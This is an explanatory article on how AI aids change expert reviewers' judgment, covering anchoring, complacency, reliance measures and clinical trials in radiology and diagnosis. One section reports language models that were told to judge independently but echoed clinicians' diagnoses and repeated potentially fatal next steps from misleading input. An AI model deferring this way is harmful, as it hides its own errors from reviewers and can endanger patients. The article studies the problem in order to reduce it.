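# How AI Assistance Changes Skill and Responsibility in Expert Review

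## What expert review is and how an aid's effect on it is measured

In expert review, a trained person examines a case, document or other output and signs a judgment on it. Reading screening mammograms is a typical example, and radiologists increasingly open scans that software has already marked. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and scored particular regions of the image from 1 to 98, according to the medical news outlet AJMC (2026). One or two radiologists then read the examination and decided whether anything looked like cancer.

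Doctors, lawyers and auditors now work in similar arrangements. How does an AI system's existing assessment change the expert's judgment, attention, skill and share of the blame? A narrower question for designers is whether an aid that presents the reviewer with a question preserves expert judgment better than one that recommends an answer.

### Judging, signing and answering for the result

A clinician making a diagnosis, a radiologist reporting a scan, a lawyer signing a court filing and an auditor signing an opinion on a company's accounts all judge matters that most people could not judge reliably. They put their names to their judgments and are accountable if those judgments prove wrong. Using an AI system does not formally change this. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual setting in high-stakes fields as one where the expert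 can override the system and is responsible for the final decision.

That responsibility covers more than being right. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) point out that professionals in law and healthcare also have a duty to gather and weigh the relevant information and to know the reasons for what they do. A reviewer who copies a correct answer from the aid may still be unable to defend it.

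### The range of aids

Aids differ in how much of the judgment they supply. A recommendation-style aid gives the reviewer a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. A question-style aid gives the reviewer a question about the case or their reasoning instead. A less prescriptive aid is any aid that does not recommend one specific answer, including critiques, which comment on a judgment the reviewer has already made. The table lists aids from most to least prescriptive for an invented case in which an auditor must decide whether a company may still count an overdue customer debt at full value.

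| Aid | What the auditor might see |
|---|---|
| An answer | "Write the debt off." |
| An answer with an explanation | "Write the debt off: it is 200 days overdue and the customer has broken two payment plans." |
| A list of options | "Write off, reduce by half, or keep at full value." |
| Evidence alone | The customer's payment history, with no verdict |
| A critique | After the auditor approves full value: "This valuation leaves out the two broken payment plans." |
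| A question | "What would have to happen for this customer to pay in full?" |

One product can combine several of these. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 119 radiologists in the German screening programme who could choose, for each scan, whether to use a viewer with two AI features. One feature gave an answer by tagging some scans "normal" in the worklist. The other, called the safety net, gave a critique. If a radiologist had already read a scan as unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Among 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the viewer, the alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, and 204 of those women were diagnosed with cancer.

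The forms are less distinct than the table suggests. When only two verdicts are possible, an objection to "unsuspicious" reveals the software's verdict. The safety net differs from the "normal" tag mainly in its timing, since it appears after the radiologist has formed a judgment to compare with it.

Fischer and colleagues describe other designs near the less prescriptive end. Some systems present the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to the physician, and some researchers have proposed systems that play devil's advocate. Another design rewrites an explanation as a question, so the physician has to consider whether a headache means flu rather than read a claim that it does. The wording of the question still matters a good deal, because it names a candidate answer.

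Researchers in information systems drew a related distinction long before current AI. Silver (1991), in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*, examined how decision software influences its users, whether or not its designers intend it to, and proposed a typology of deliberate guidance. Parkes (2010), in *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, explains the two forms from Silver's work that matter most for expert review. Suggestive guidance recommends how to proceed, either on the final choice or on a step toward it. Informative guidance supplies relevant material, such as definitions, and leaves the user to draw conclusions. Critiques and questions don't fit neatly into either form, because they can influence a person without recommending anything or adding facts.

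Parkes built both suggestive and informative guidance into software for deciding whether to liquidate a failing company or let it keep trading. For the step on whether the insolvency practitioner would get paid, the suggestive version proposed an answer based on the user's replies about available funds and possible challenges to the fees, while the informative version explained terms in the questions. Among 122 novices, suggestive guidance in particular brought the software's final recommendation closer to expert opinion. But everyone worked on the same case, and all three experts consulted had favoured liquidation, so guidance that merely pushed people towards liquidating would have scored just as well.

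In two earlier experiments by Montazemi, Wang and colleagues (1996), people with suggestive guidance did significantly better on the simpler task than people with informative guidance. On the more complex task, people with informative guidance did better, and suggestive guidance brought no significant gain over pencil and paper. The better form of aid may therefore depend on the task.

### Terms for what can go wrong

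Anchoring occurs when an answer seen early pulls a person's later judgment toward it. Complacency means doing less to check an aid that is usually right. Over-reliance means accepting the aid's output when it is wrong. The literature often calls this automation bias, as does the European AI Act, which requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of the tendency. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the aid's output when it is right. Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person once had, and it shows when they work without the aid.

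Experimenters can count cases of over-reliance and under-reliance, and anchoring and complacency are possible reasons for them. A radiologist may study the whole scan carefully but still accept a wrong mark because it influenced how they read the scan (anchoring), or may accept it after barely looking at the scan (complacency). Both cases count as over-reliance, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

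Researchers also define over-reliance and under-reliance differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. It measures over-reliance as how often the user switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, and under-reliance as how often the user did not switch when it was right. Schoeffer and colleagues compare totals instead, so a reviewer over-relies by accepting more recommendations than the AI gets right and under-relies by accepting fewer.

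Their own example shows that the total number of recommendations accepted can mislead. Suppose an AI system is right in seven cases out of ten and two reviewers each accept seven of its recommendations. The first accepts the seven correct ones and rejects the rest, so all ten decisions are right. The second accepts all three wrong ones and four correct ones, so only four decisions are right. Judged by the total, both rely on the system exactly as much as they should, because each accepts as many recommendations as the system gets right.

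### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

Accuracy with the aid is measured across all cases together. Sánchez (2026) reports the final MASAI results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, was 80.5% for screening with AI support and 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

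Accuracy when the aid is wrong covers only the cases the aid gets wrong, and it can move in the other direction. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the size of the drop in ordinary practice is uncertain.

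A third measurement is the reviewer's accuracy after the aid is removed. Sánchez's example comes from four Polish endoscopy centres, where 19 experienced endoscopists looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI detection came into routine use, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Nobody randomised the endoscopists or the patients, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall.

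These figures come from different people doing different tasks, and none can substitute for another. A hospital could truthfully report better results with an aid while its staff became worse at catching the aid's mistakes and at working without it.

Accuracy when the aid is wrong also needs an unaided baseline, because cases that software gets wrong are often hard for people too. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a dermatology study of 223 participants who averaged 15.5 years of experience in the field. On the five cases with misleading advice, they were right 51.0% of the time before seeing the advice and 43.9% afterwards. The advice therefore accounts for only about seven percentage points of the wrong answers, which the second figure alone would not show. The baseline mattered even more in a trip-planning study, where final accuracy under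 wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across six versions of the task. Most of that spread existed before anyone saw the advice, and average accuracy fell only from 47.3% before the advice to 45.7% after it.

A reviewer who ignores the aid never over-relies on it, so a high score on cases where the aid is wrong doesn't prove good judgment. In Liu's study of art judgments, participants who did best on the five trials with misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 trials with correct advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends reporting people's responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately, alongside overall accuracy.

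Published studies report some of these measurements more often than others. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies chosen because they measured whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, so they provide limited evidence about experts. Studies of this kind also rarely measure deskilling.

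### A formula for aided accuracy

Simple arithmetic connects overall accuracy to accuracy on the aid's right and wrong cases. Let a be the aid's accuracy, q1 the reviewer's accuracy when the aid is right, and q0 the reviewer's accuracy when the aid is wrong. Then:

**aided accuracy = a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0**

The first term is the share of all cases in which the aid and the reviewer are both right. The second is the share in which the aid is wrong but the reviewer is right. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct acceptances plus correct overrides. With more than two possible answers, a reviewer who overrides a wrong answer must also find the correct one.

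A question-style aid proposes no answer that could be right or wrong, so *a* refers to the answer the system behind the question would have given. An experimenter can then compare a question and a recommendation on the same cases.

Suppose a hospital tests two aids built on the same AI model, one that gives reviewers a recommendation and one that asks them a question. With the recommendation, reviewers are right in 95% of cases where the model is right (q1 = 0.95) and 40% of cases where it is wrong (q0 = 0.40). With the question, the figures are 86% and 75% (q1 = 0.86, q0 = 0.75). Which aid leads to more correct decisions depends on how accurate the model is.

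| Model's accuracy (a) | Aided accuracy with the recommendation | Aided accuracy with the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.849 |
| 0.80 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| 0.60 | 0.730 | 0.816 |

The recommendation has an advantage of 0.09 over the question on cases the model gets right, and the question has an advantage of 0.35 on cases the model gets wrong. The two aids perform equally well when 0.09 × a = 0.35 × (1 − a), where a is the share of cases the model gets right. This gives a = 0.35 / 0.44, or about 0.80.

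The two aids also lead to different kinds of error. In 1,000 cases at a = 0.90, reviewers with the recommendation make 105 errors, 60 of them on the 100 cases that the model gets wrong. Reviewers with the question make 151 errors, but only 25 are on those 100 cases. If the model's mistakes are the more serious ones, the aid with fewer total errors will be the wrong choice. The model alone would score 0.90, above both aided figures, so neither arrangement reaches complementarity, where human and AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone.

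In screening, overall accuracy can be almost useless. Eisemann and colleagues report cancer diagnoses in 6.2 of every 1,000 women screened, so software that called every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time and find no cancers. The formula must therefore use separate values for women with and without cancer, just as screening trials report sensitivity and specificity separately.

The worked example holds q1 and q0 fixed while a changes, but with real reviewers they may change with a. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on automation that performs well and under-rely on automation that performs badly. If so, q0 could be lowest where a is highest.

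Reviewers can also adjust to an aid as they use it. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of 30 trials. After seeing the advice, players chose a good move in 69.6% of trials 11 to 20, 20.8% of trials 21 to 25 and 32.8% of trials 26 to 30. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop. The advice stayed poor for the last ten trials, so the late improvement suggests that players had begun to treat it differently. Over months of routine use, q0 could instead worsen, because catching an aid's mistakes draws on the same unaided skill that may have declined in the Polish endoscopists.

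## Anchoring: how a machine's answer pulls the expert's judgment

Seeing the AI's answer early pulls an expert's judgment toward it, which helps when the answer is right and leads to over-reliance when it is wrong. An obvious remedy is to have the expert judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. This has had mixed results in trials, partly because the expert's answer also influences the AI's.

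### How the pull works

Psychologists usually explain anchoring in three steps. A person sees an answer, looks first for evidence that supports it, and then stops too soon when adjusting away from it.

Suppose a radiologist is grading a mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and software suggests category 4, which usually leads to a biopsy. The radiologist first looks for anything that might justify a 4, and a slightly irregular edge that they would normally not mention now seems important. Knowing that software makes mistakes, the radiologist then considers lower grades but stops at 3, the first that seems defensible. Without the suggestion, the same person might have chosen 2. A reminder to look harder might help a complacent reader, but it would do little here because this radiologist examined the image carefully throughout.

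Researchers have measured the overall effect much more often than the separate steps. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment in which physicians accepted correct suggested diagnoses more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. The reviewers attribute this to people favouring information that confirms a suggestion. Researchers also tracked the eyes of the ten British breast-screening readers who, with the AI's prompts, found fewer of the cancers it had missed. Sánchez notes that their gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect. This is consistent with the prompts steering their search, but their gaze would also have changed if they had simply searched less.

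Anchoring on the AI's answer helped readers on at least one scan in the same experiment. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region as suspicious without AI, but only two did so with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

### Weight of advice

Where people give a number both before and after seeing advice, researchers can measure how far they moved. Weight of advice is the shift towards the advice divided by the initial distance from it:

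**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a blood clot in the lung. An AI system puts the chance at 60%, and the physician revises the estimate to 50%. The physician has moved 30 of the 40 points between the two original estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If the two agree from the start, the gap is zero and the weight is undefined.

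A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. The weight is 0.75 whether the physician moved to 50% because the AI's output mentioned a swollen calf they had overlooked or because they simply deferred to the machine. If the system is much more accurate than the physician, a weight close to 1 may be best.

An average weight, like a count of accepted recommendations, can hide whether a physician distinguishes good advice from bad. If half the advice is good, a physician who gives good advice a weight of 0.9 and bad advice 0.1 has the same average, 0.5, as one who gives all advice a weight of 0.5.

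The measure also requires the expert's own first estimate. If the AI's answer comes first, researchers don't know what the expert would have estimated without it, so they have to compare people who saw different advice or no advice. Some of the best-known results on experts come from studies that made only part of that comparison.

### What wrong suggestions do to experts

In an early radiology study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had set the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

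| Readers | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group of radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America. Thomas Dratsch, the lead author, was surprised that the AI's suggestions affected even this group.

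The experiment can't establish how much of the 60-percentage-point gap in inexperienced readers' accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions was due to the wrong ones, because it had no comparison with reading unaided. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If inexperienced readers would have graded 60% of all the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. But if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually hard, and the same readers would have graded only 30% of them correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 10 points.

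The comparison between experience groups has the same problem. Very experienced readers may have resisted the wrong suggestions better, or they may have been better at grading those mammograms. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence of a pull. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers were more likely than the other two groups to follow it. On the researchers' measure of bias towards the suggestion, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

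Experiments with a baseline generally find smaller losses than the 60-point gap suggests. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes research led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan, in which a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by just over 11 points. When the biased model also gave explanations, the loss was still about nine points. Liu's reanalysis of dermatology decisions found a loss of about seven points from misleading advice. The British screening readers lost far more, but their test set was small and researchers had filled it with AI errors.

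Incorrect advice can mislead experts whether they think it comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Software can also mislead experts without being a modern AI system. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that misread electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%. Unlike the errors in Dratsch's experiment, these affected patients, but we can't tell from acceptance alone whether the clinicians were anchored by the reading or had barely checked it.

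*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, tests whether AI errors still sway physicians who have been trained in AI. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

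Physicians given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the second group's cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the others, the errors lowered scores by roughly 28 points on the cases where they appeared. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

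Both groups worked on the same cases, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap, though they might in the mammography experiment. But again nobody worked without AI, so the 14-point gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the benefit of good advice, which the second group missed.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial with trained physicians in Pakistan, in which those without a language model averaged only 42.6%. If the physicians in Qazi's trial would have scored about the same alone, recommendations that were wrong half the time still left them better off than no recommendations. The two trials may have used different cases, so this is only a possibility. Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group, so their result shows that training did not remove the problem, but not whether it reduced it.

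### Judging the case first

If a suggested answer influences what evidence experts look for, those who have already searched and reached a view should be harder to mislead. But their own first answer may then become the anchor, so that they revise it too little when the machine's answer is better.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's answer before and after they wrote their own. They recruited 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and set up a version of GPT-4 to work with them on written cases. In the AI-first group, physicians entered the case and read the AI's diagnoses and recommended next steps before writing their own. In the AI-second group, physicians first wrote answers using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers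 into the system, read its output and decided whether to revise. The system could also produce a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses and criticising each.

Average scores were 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second, and 75% with conventional resources. The 75% is the average for the AI-second physicians' own first answers, so their improvement to 82% includes any benefit from looking at a case twice.

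The three-point difference between the orders could easily be chance, since its confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the AI going second to 7.6 in favour of it going first. The trial was designed to detect a difference of about ten points. The result was clearer for actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps, where the AI-first group did 8.9 points better, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. The groups were almost equal at identifying evidence for and against each diagnosis, so the advantage lay in their conclusions.

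Anchoring on an accurate AI would produce this result. On its own the AI scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), well above the unaided physicians, and the researchers planted no errors, so a physician drawn towards its answers would usually have gained. Judging before seeing the AI's answer might still improve accuracy when the AI is wrong, yet lower average accuracy because the AI is rarely wrong. To test this, researchers would need to combine Everett's two orders with planted errors like those in Qazi's trial.

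In the AI-second results, committing to an answer first protected physicians only partially. After they read the AI's output, their scores for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In those 12 cases, they had written down a better answer and then gave up at least part of it.

The two groups differed in more than the order of the answers. AI-second physicians were supposed to see the comparison table automatically, but it did not appear in 10% of their cases. AI-first physicians could choose whether to see it. More importantly, the AI-second group may have received a less useful second opinion.

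### When the clinician's answer steers the AI

A second opinion is valuable because it is independent. Agreement between two physicians is much stronger evidence for a diagnosis when they reach it separately than when the second repeats it after reading the first one's notes.

Everett and colleagues had instructed their system to disregard the physician's answers when making its own assessment. They later checked whether it did in a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group. When the model received the physician's answers along with the case, its assessment contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it analysed the case first. For recommended next steps, overlap was complete in 52% of cases, compared with 24%. The sample was small and the researchers planned this check only after the trial, but a difference in diagnoses of about 14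 cases to one is hard to attribute to chance.

Physicians could not easily notice this because the output looked like a separate analysis. In the AI-second group, 97% said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses, but some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own ideas repeated in the output.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) followed with a larger test of 21 configurations of eight language models, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analysed the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's reasoning, either an expert's list that included the correct diagnosis or a misleading list that left it out. The researchers still told it to analyse the case independently.

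With the expert's list, all 21 configurations included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Much of this gain could be copying, since the right answer was already in the text. With the misleading list, the average fell by 5.4 points, and 14 configurations got significantly worse.

The average hides large differences between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its reasoning turned off, but only between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings. Lopez and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the cases from Everett's trial. At least three of its diagnoses matched the clinician's in 8.3% of runs when it had not seen the clinician's diagnoses, and in 79.4% when it had. The AI's strong tendency to repeat the clinician's diagnoses in that trial may therefore reflect an older model more than AI systems in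 general.

Models that kept the right diagnosis could still repeat bad plans. The misleading lists included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, and physicians rated how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps rated potentially fatal. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11.1%. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. In the three newer models tested, telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to the misleading lists.

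These were simulations, with no physician reading the output, so they don't show how often a wrong diagnosis would remain after the whole exchange. They do suggest a simple change to the AI-second arrangement. Software can analyse the case before it receives anything from the clinician, then hold back the result until the clinician has answered, so that neither answer influences the other. Requiring independent judgment also has drawbacks, including the time an expert must spend working up every case.

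### When experts take too little from the AI

Experts can also get too little from good advice. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, half of 50 American physicians could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) alongside their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources. The confidence interval for the difference ran from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

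Some physicians in the trial may never have seen answers as good as those behind the 92%. The researchers obtained that score with a prompt they had developed and refined, while the physicians typed whatever they liked. The trial therefore doesn't establish that physicians under-relied on the model by rejecting excellent answers. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as one explanation. Physicians may also have held to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but Sánchez points out that nobody tested any of these explanations.

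*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a 2023 working paper, provides more direct evidence about how experts weigh advice. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's probabilities on the screen. Judged against the combined assessment of five specialist chest radiologists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its predictions did not make participants more accurate on average.

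When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way, that would correspond to a weight of advice of about 0.18. The shift helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and hurt when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped when the radiologists were unsure, and hurt when they were already confident that the disease was absent. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

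Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

An invented case shows how these mistakes combine. A radiologist's own reading puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. Taken alone, the AI's prediction is six times as likely if the patient has the disease as if not. But the AI and the radiologist have both responded to the same shadow, so once the radiologist's reading is taken into account, the prediction is only 1.5 times as likely. Three ways of updating then give different answers:

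| How the radiologist updates | Calculation | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for the overlap | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |
| Treats the prediction as wholly new evidence | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Does the same but gives it half weight | 0.25 × √6 ≈ 0.61 | 38% |

(The calculations are in odds, and the researchers use a logarithmic scale, so half weight means taking the square root of six.) The radiologist in the last row discounts the AI but still overestimates the chance of disease. If further tests are justified only above a 33% chance, this radiologist orders tests that the evidence doesn't support. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that double-counting the same evidence can make the AI's help harmful, while discounting alone never would.

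Radiologists can give an AI system too little weight overall and still move too far toward its answer in particular cases. General advice to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would correct some errors and add others. Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output as a safeguard. The radiologists in this experiment saw probabilities, and had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output before they began, but uncertain predictions still made them less accurate.

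Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer doesn't seem to have solved the problem either. In one part of the experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality. They propose splitting the work, so that the AI decides some cases alone and radiologists decide others without seeing its prediction. Few cases would go to a radiologist with AI help unless radiologists learned to combine its predictions with their own information better. The AI was an academic system that used only the image, so a newer one could change how the cases are divided.

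### Trials since then

Later trials of language models have mostly found larger benefits than Goh and colleagues did. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring method. Physicians' unaided scores were almost identical in the two trials and the AI's own score was slightly lower in the later one, but assisted physicians reached 82% or 85%. Everett and colleagues credit their redesigned system, which was instructed to analyse each case and compare its answers with the physician's. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test the system against ordinary ChatGPT in the same trial, and their participants had more experience with generative AI than Goh and colleagues' did.

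The trial of trained physicians in Pakistan found an even larger gain, from 42.6% without a language model to 71.4% with one. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 American physicians, those with GPT-4 also scored higher on questions about managing patients, which often have no single right answer. The result in Goh's trial therefore seems to reflect the system, users and tasks in that trial more than a fixed limit on what physicians can gain.

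*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a further trial, which tried to help physicians tell good advice from bad. The 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the additions together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed little. The traffic light also gave physicians new information about which recommendations were likely to be wrong, but it would be less useful if the other models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

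## Complacency: how checking declines when the aid is usually right

A complacent radiologist studies less of the scan or signs the report without looking, whereas an anchored one may study the whole scan and still misjudge it. Reliable software encourages complacency because nearly every check confirms its output.

### Attention and rare errors

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute complacency to where people direct their attention. They reviewed experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. The tasks competed for attention, and people gave less of it to monitoring the automated system. Both experts and novices did this, and practice alone did not stop it.

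Radiologists in breast screening face the same competition for their time. In many programmes they read hundreds of images a week, as Eisemann and colleagues note, and most show no cancer. Time spent on a scan that software has tagged "normal" leaves less for the next one, so shifting attention to the harder scans is sensible up to a point.

When reviewers skip checks, their experience seems to confirm that the checks were unnecessary. If an aid is right in 98% of cases, 49 out of 50 skipped checks do no harm. The reviewer may never learn about the error in the fiftieth, since a missed cancer, for example, can take years to be discovered.

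The few errors are also harder to spot when the reviewer does look. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they expect to find nothing and stop sooner. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. As an aid improves, its errors become rarer, so a reviewer may miss a larger share of them without deciding to check less.

Some errors take no skill to find. Lawyers who filed invented citations could have caught them by looking up each case, so the prevalence effect explains little about why they missed them.

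### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose an aid handles 1,000 cases and gets 20 of them (2%) wrong. The reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the cases they check and never makes a correct answer wrong. Unchecked cases go out unchanged. The table compares a reviewer who checks every case with one who checks one in five, and adds two variations.

| Aid's error rate | What the reviewer checks | Aid's errors | Caught | Get through |
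|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Every case | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 2% | One case in five, at random | 20 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 2% | The riskiest fifth, containing 12 of the errors | 20 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| 10% | Every case | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Checking one case in five lets through about eight times as many errors as checking them all. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.8% to 98.4%, so a manager who watches that figure might not notice.

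A more accurate aid can result in more missed errors. With the aid that is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who checks everything misses 10 errors. If the hospital replaces it with the aid that is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer starts checking only one case in five, the reviewer misses about 16.

Checking less isn't always a mistake, though. If each check takes three minutes, the reviewer who skips 800 of them saves 40 hours and lets through about 14 more errors. That may be worthwhile if the errors are minor coding mistakes on invoices, but terrible if they are missed cancers. The reviewer can also improve the trade-off by checking the riskier cases, as in the third row, but only if there is some way to tell which ones those are.

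The 90% catch rate is probably too high for rare errors. If the prevalence effect reduced it to 70%, even the reviewer who checked everything would let six errors through instead of two.

### Errors of omission and commission

Reviewers make an error of omission when they miss something because the aid did not flag it, and an error of commission when they accept something the aid wrongly flagged. In mammography, the first can leave a cancer untreated and the second can send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

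Complacency can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong flag or to miss something the aid failed to flag. Omissions are harder to guard against. A wrong flag gives the reviewer something to inspect, but to catch an omission, the reviewer has to search the whole image, which the aid appeared to have done already.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured commission errors among nine readers who checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, both with and without AI. On scans where the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. Among moderately experienced readers, this fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the very experienced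 readers seem to have dismissed false marks easily. Evidence from older mammography software suggests that skilled readers are less protected against omissions.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Before modern AI, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious areas of a mammogram for them to assess. An early evaluation found that R2 ImageChecker, a leading product, marked around 90% of cancers (reported in Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output*). The American Cancer Society cited early research suggesting that CAD helped radiologists diagnose more early-stage cancers (reported in Prizemin, 2011, *Voting in CAD for Mammography*). Some doctors doubted that CAD was as good as a second radiologist, because it marked so many harmless changes.

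ImageChecker placed an average of 2.06 marks per case. Among 1,000 women, six of whom have cancer, that comes to about 2,000 marks, so radiologists had to dismiss nearly all of them. The absence of a mark was far more reliable. If the software marked 90% of cancers, it would miss fewer than one cancer among those 1,000 women. A radiologist could therefore become both sceptical of the marks and complacent about unmarked scans.

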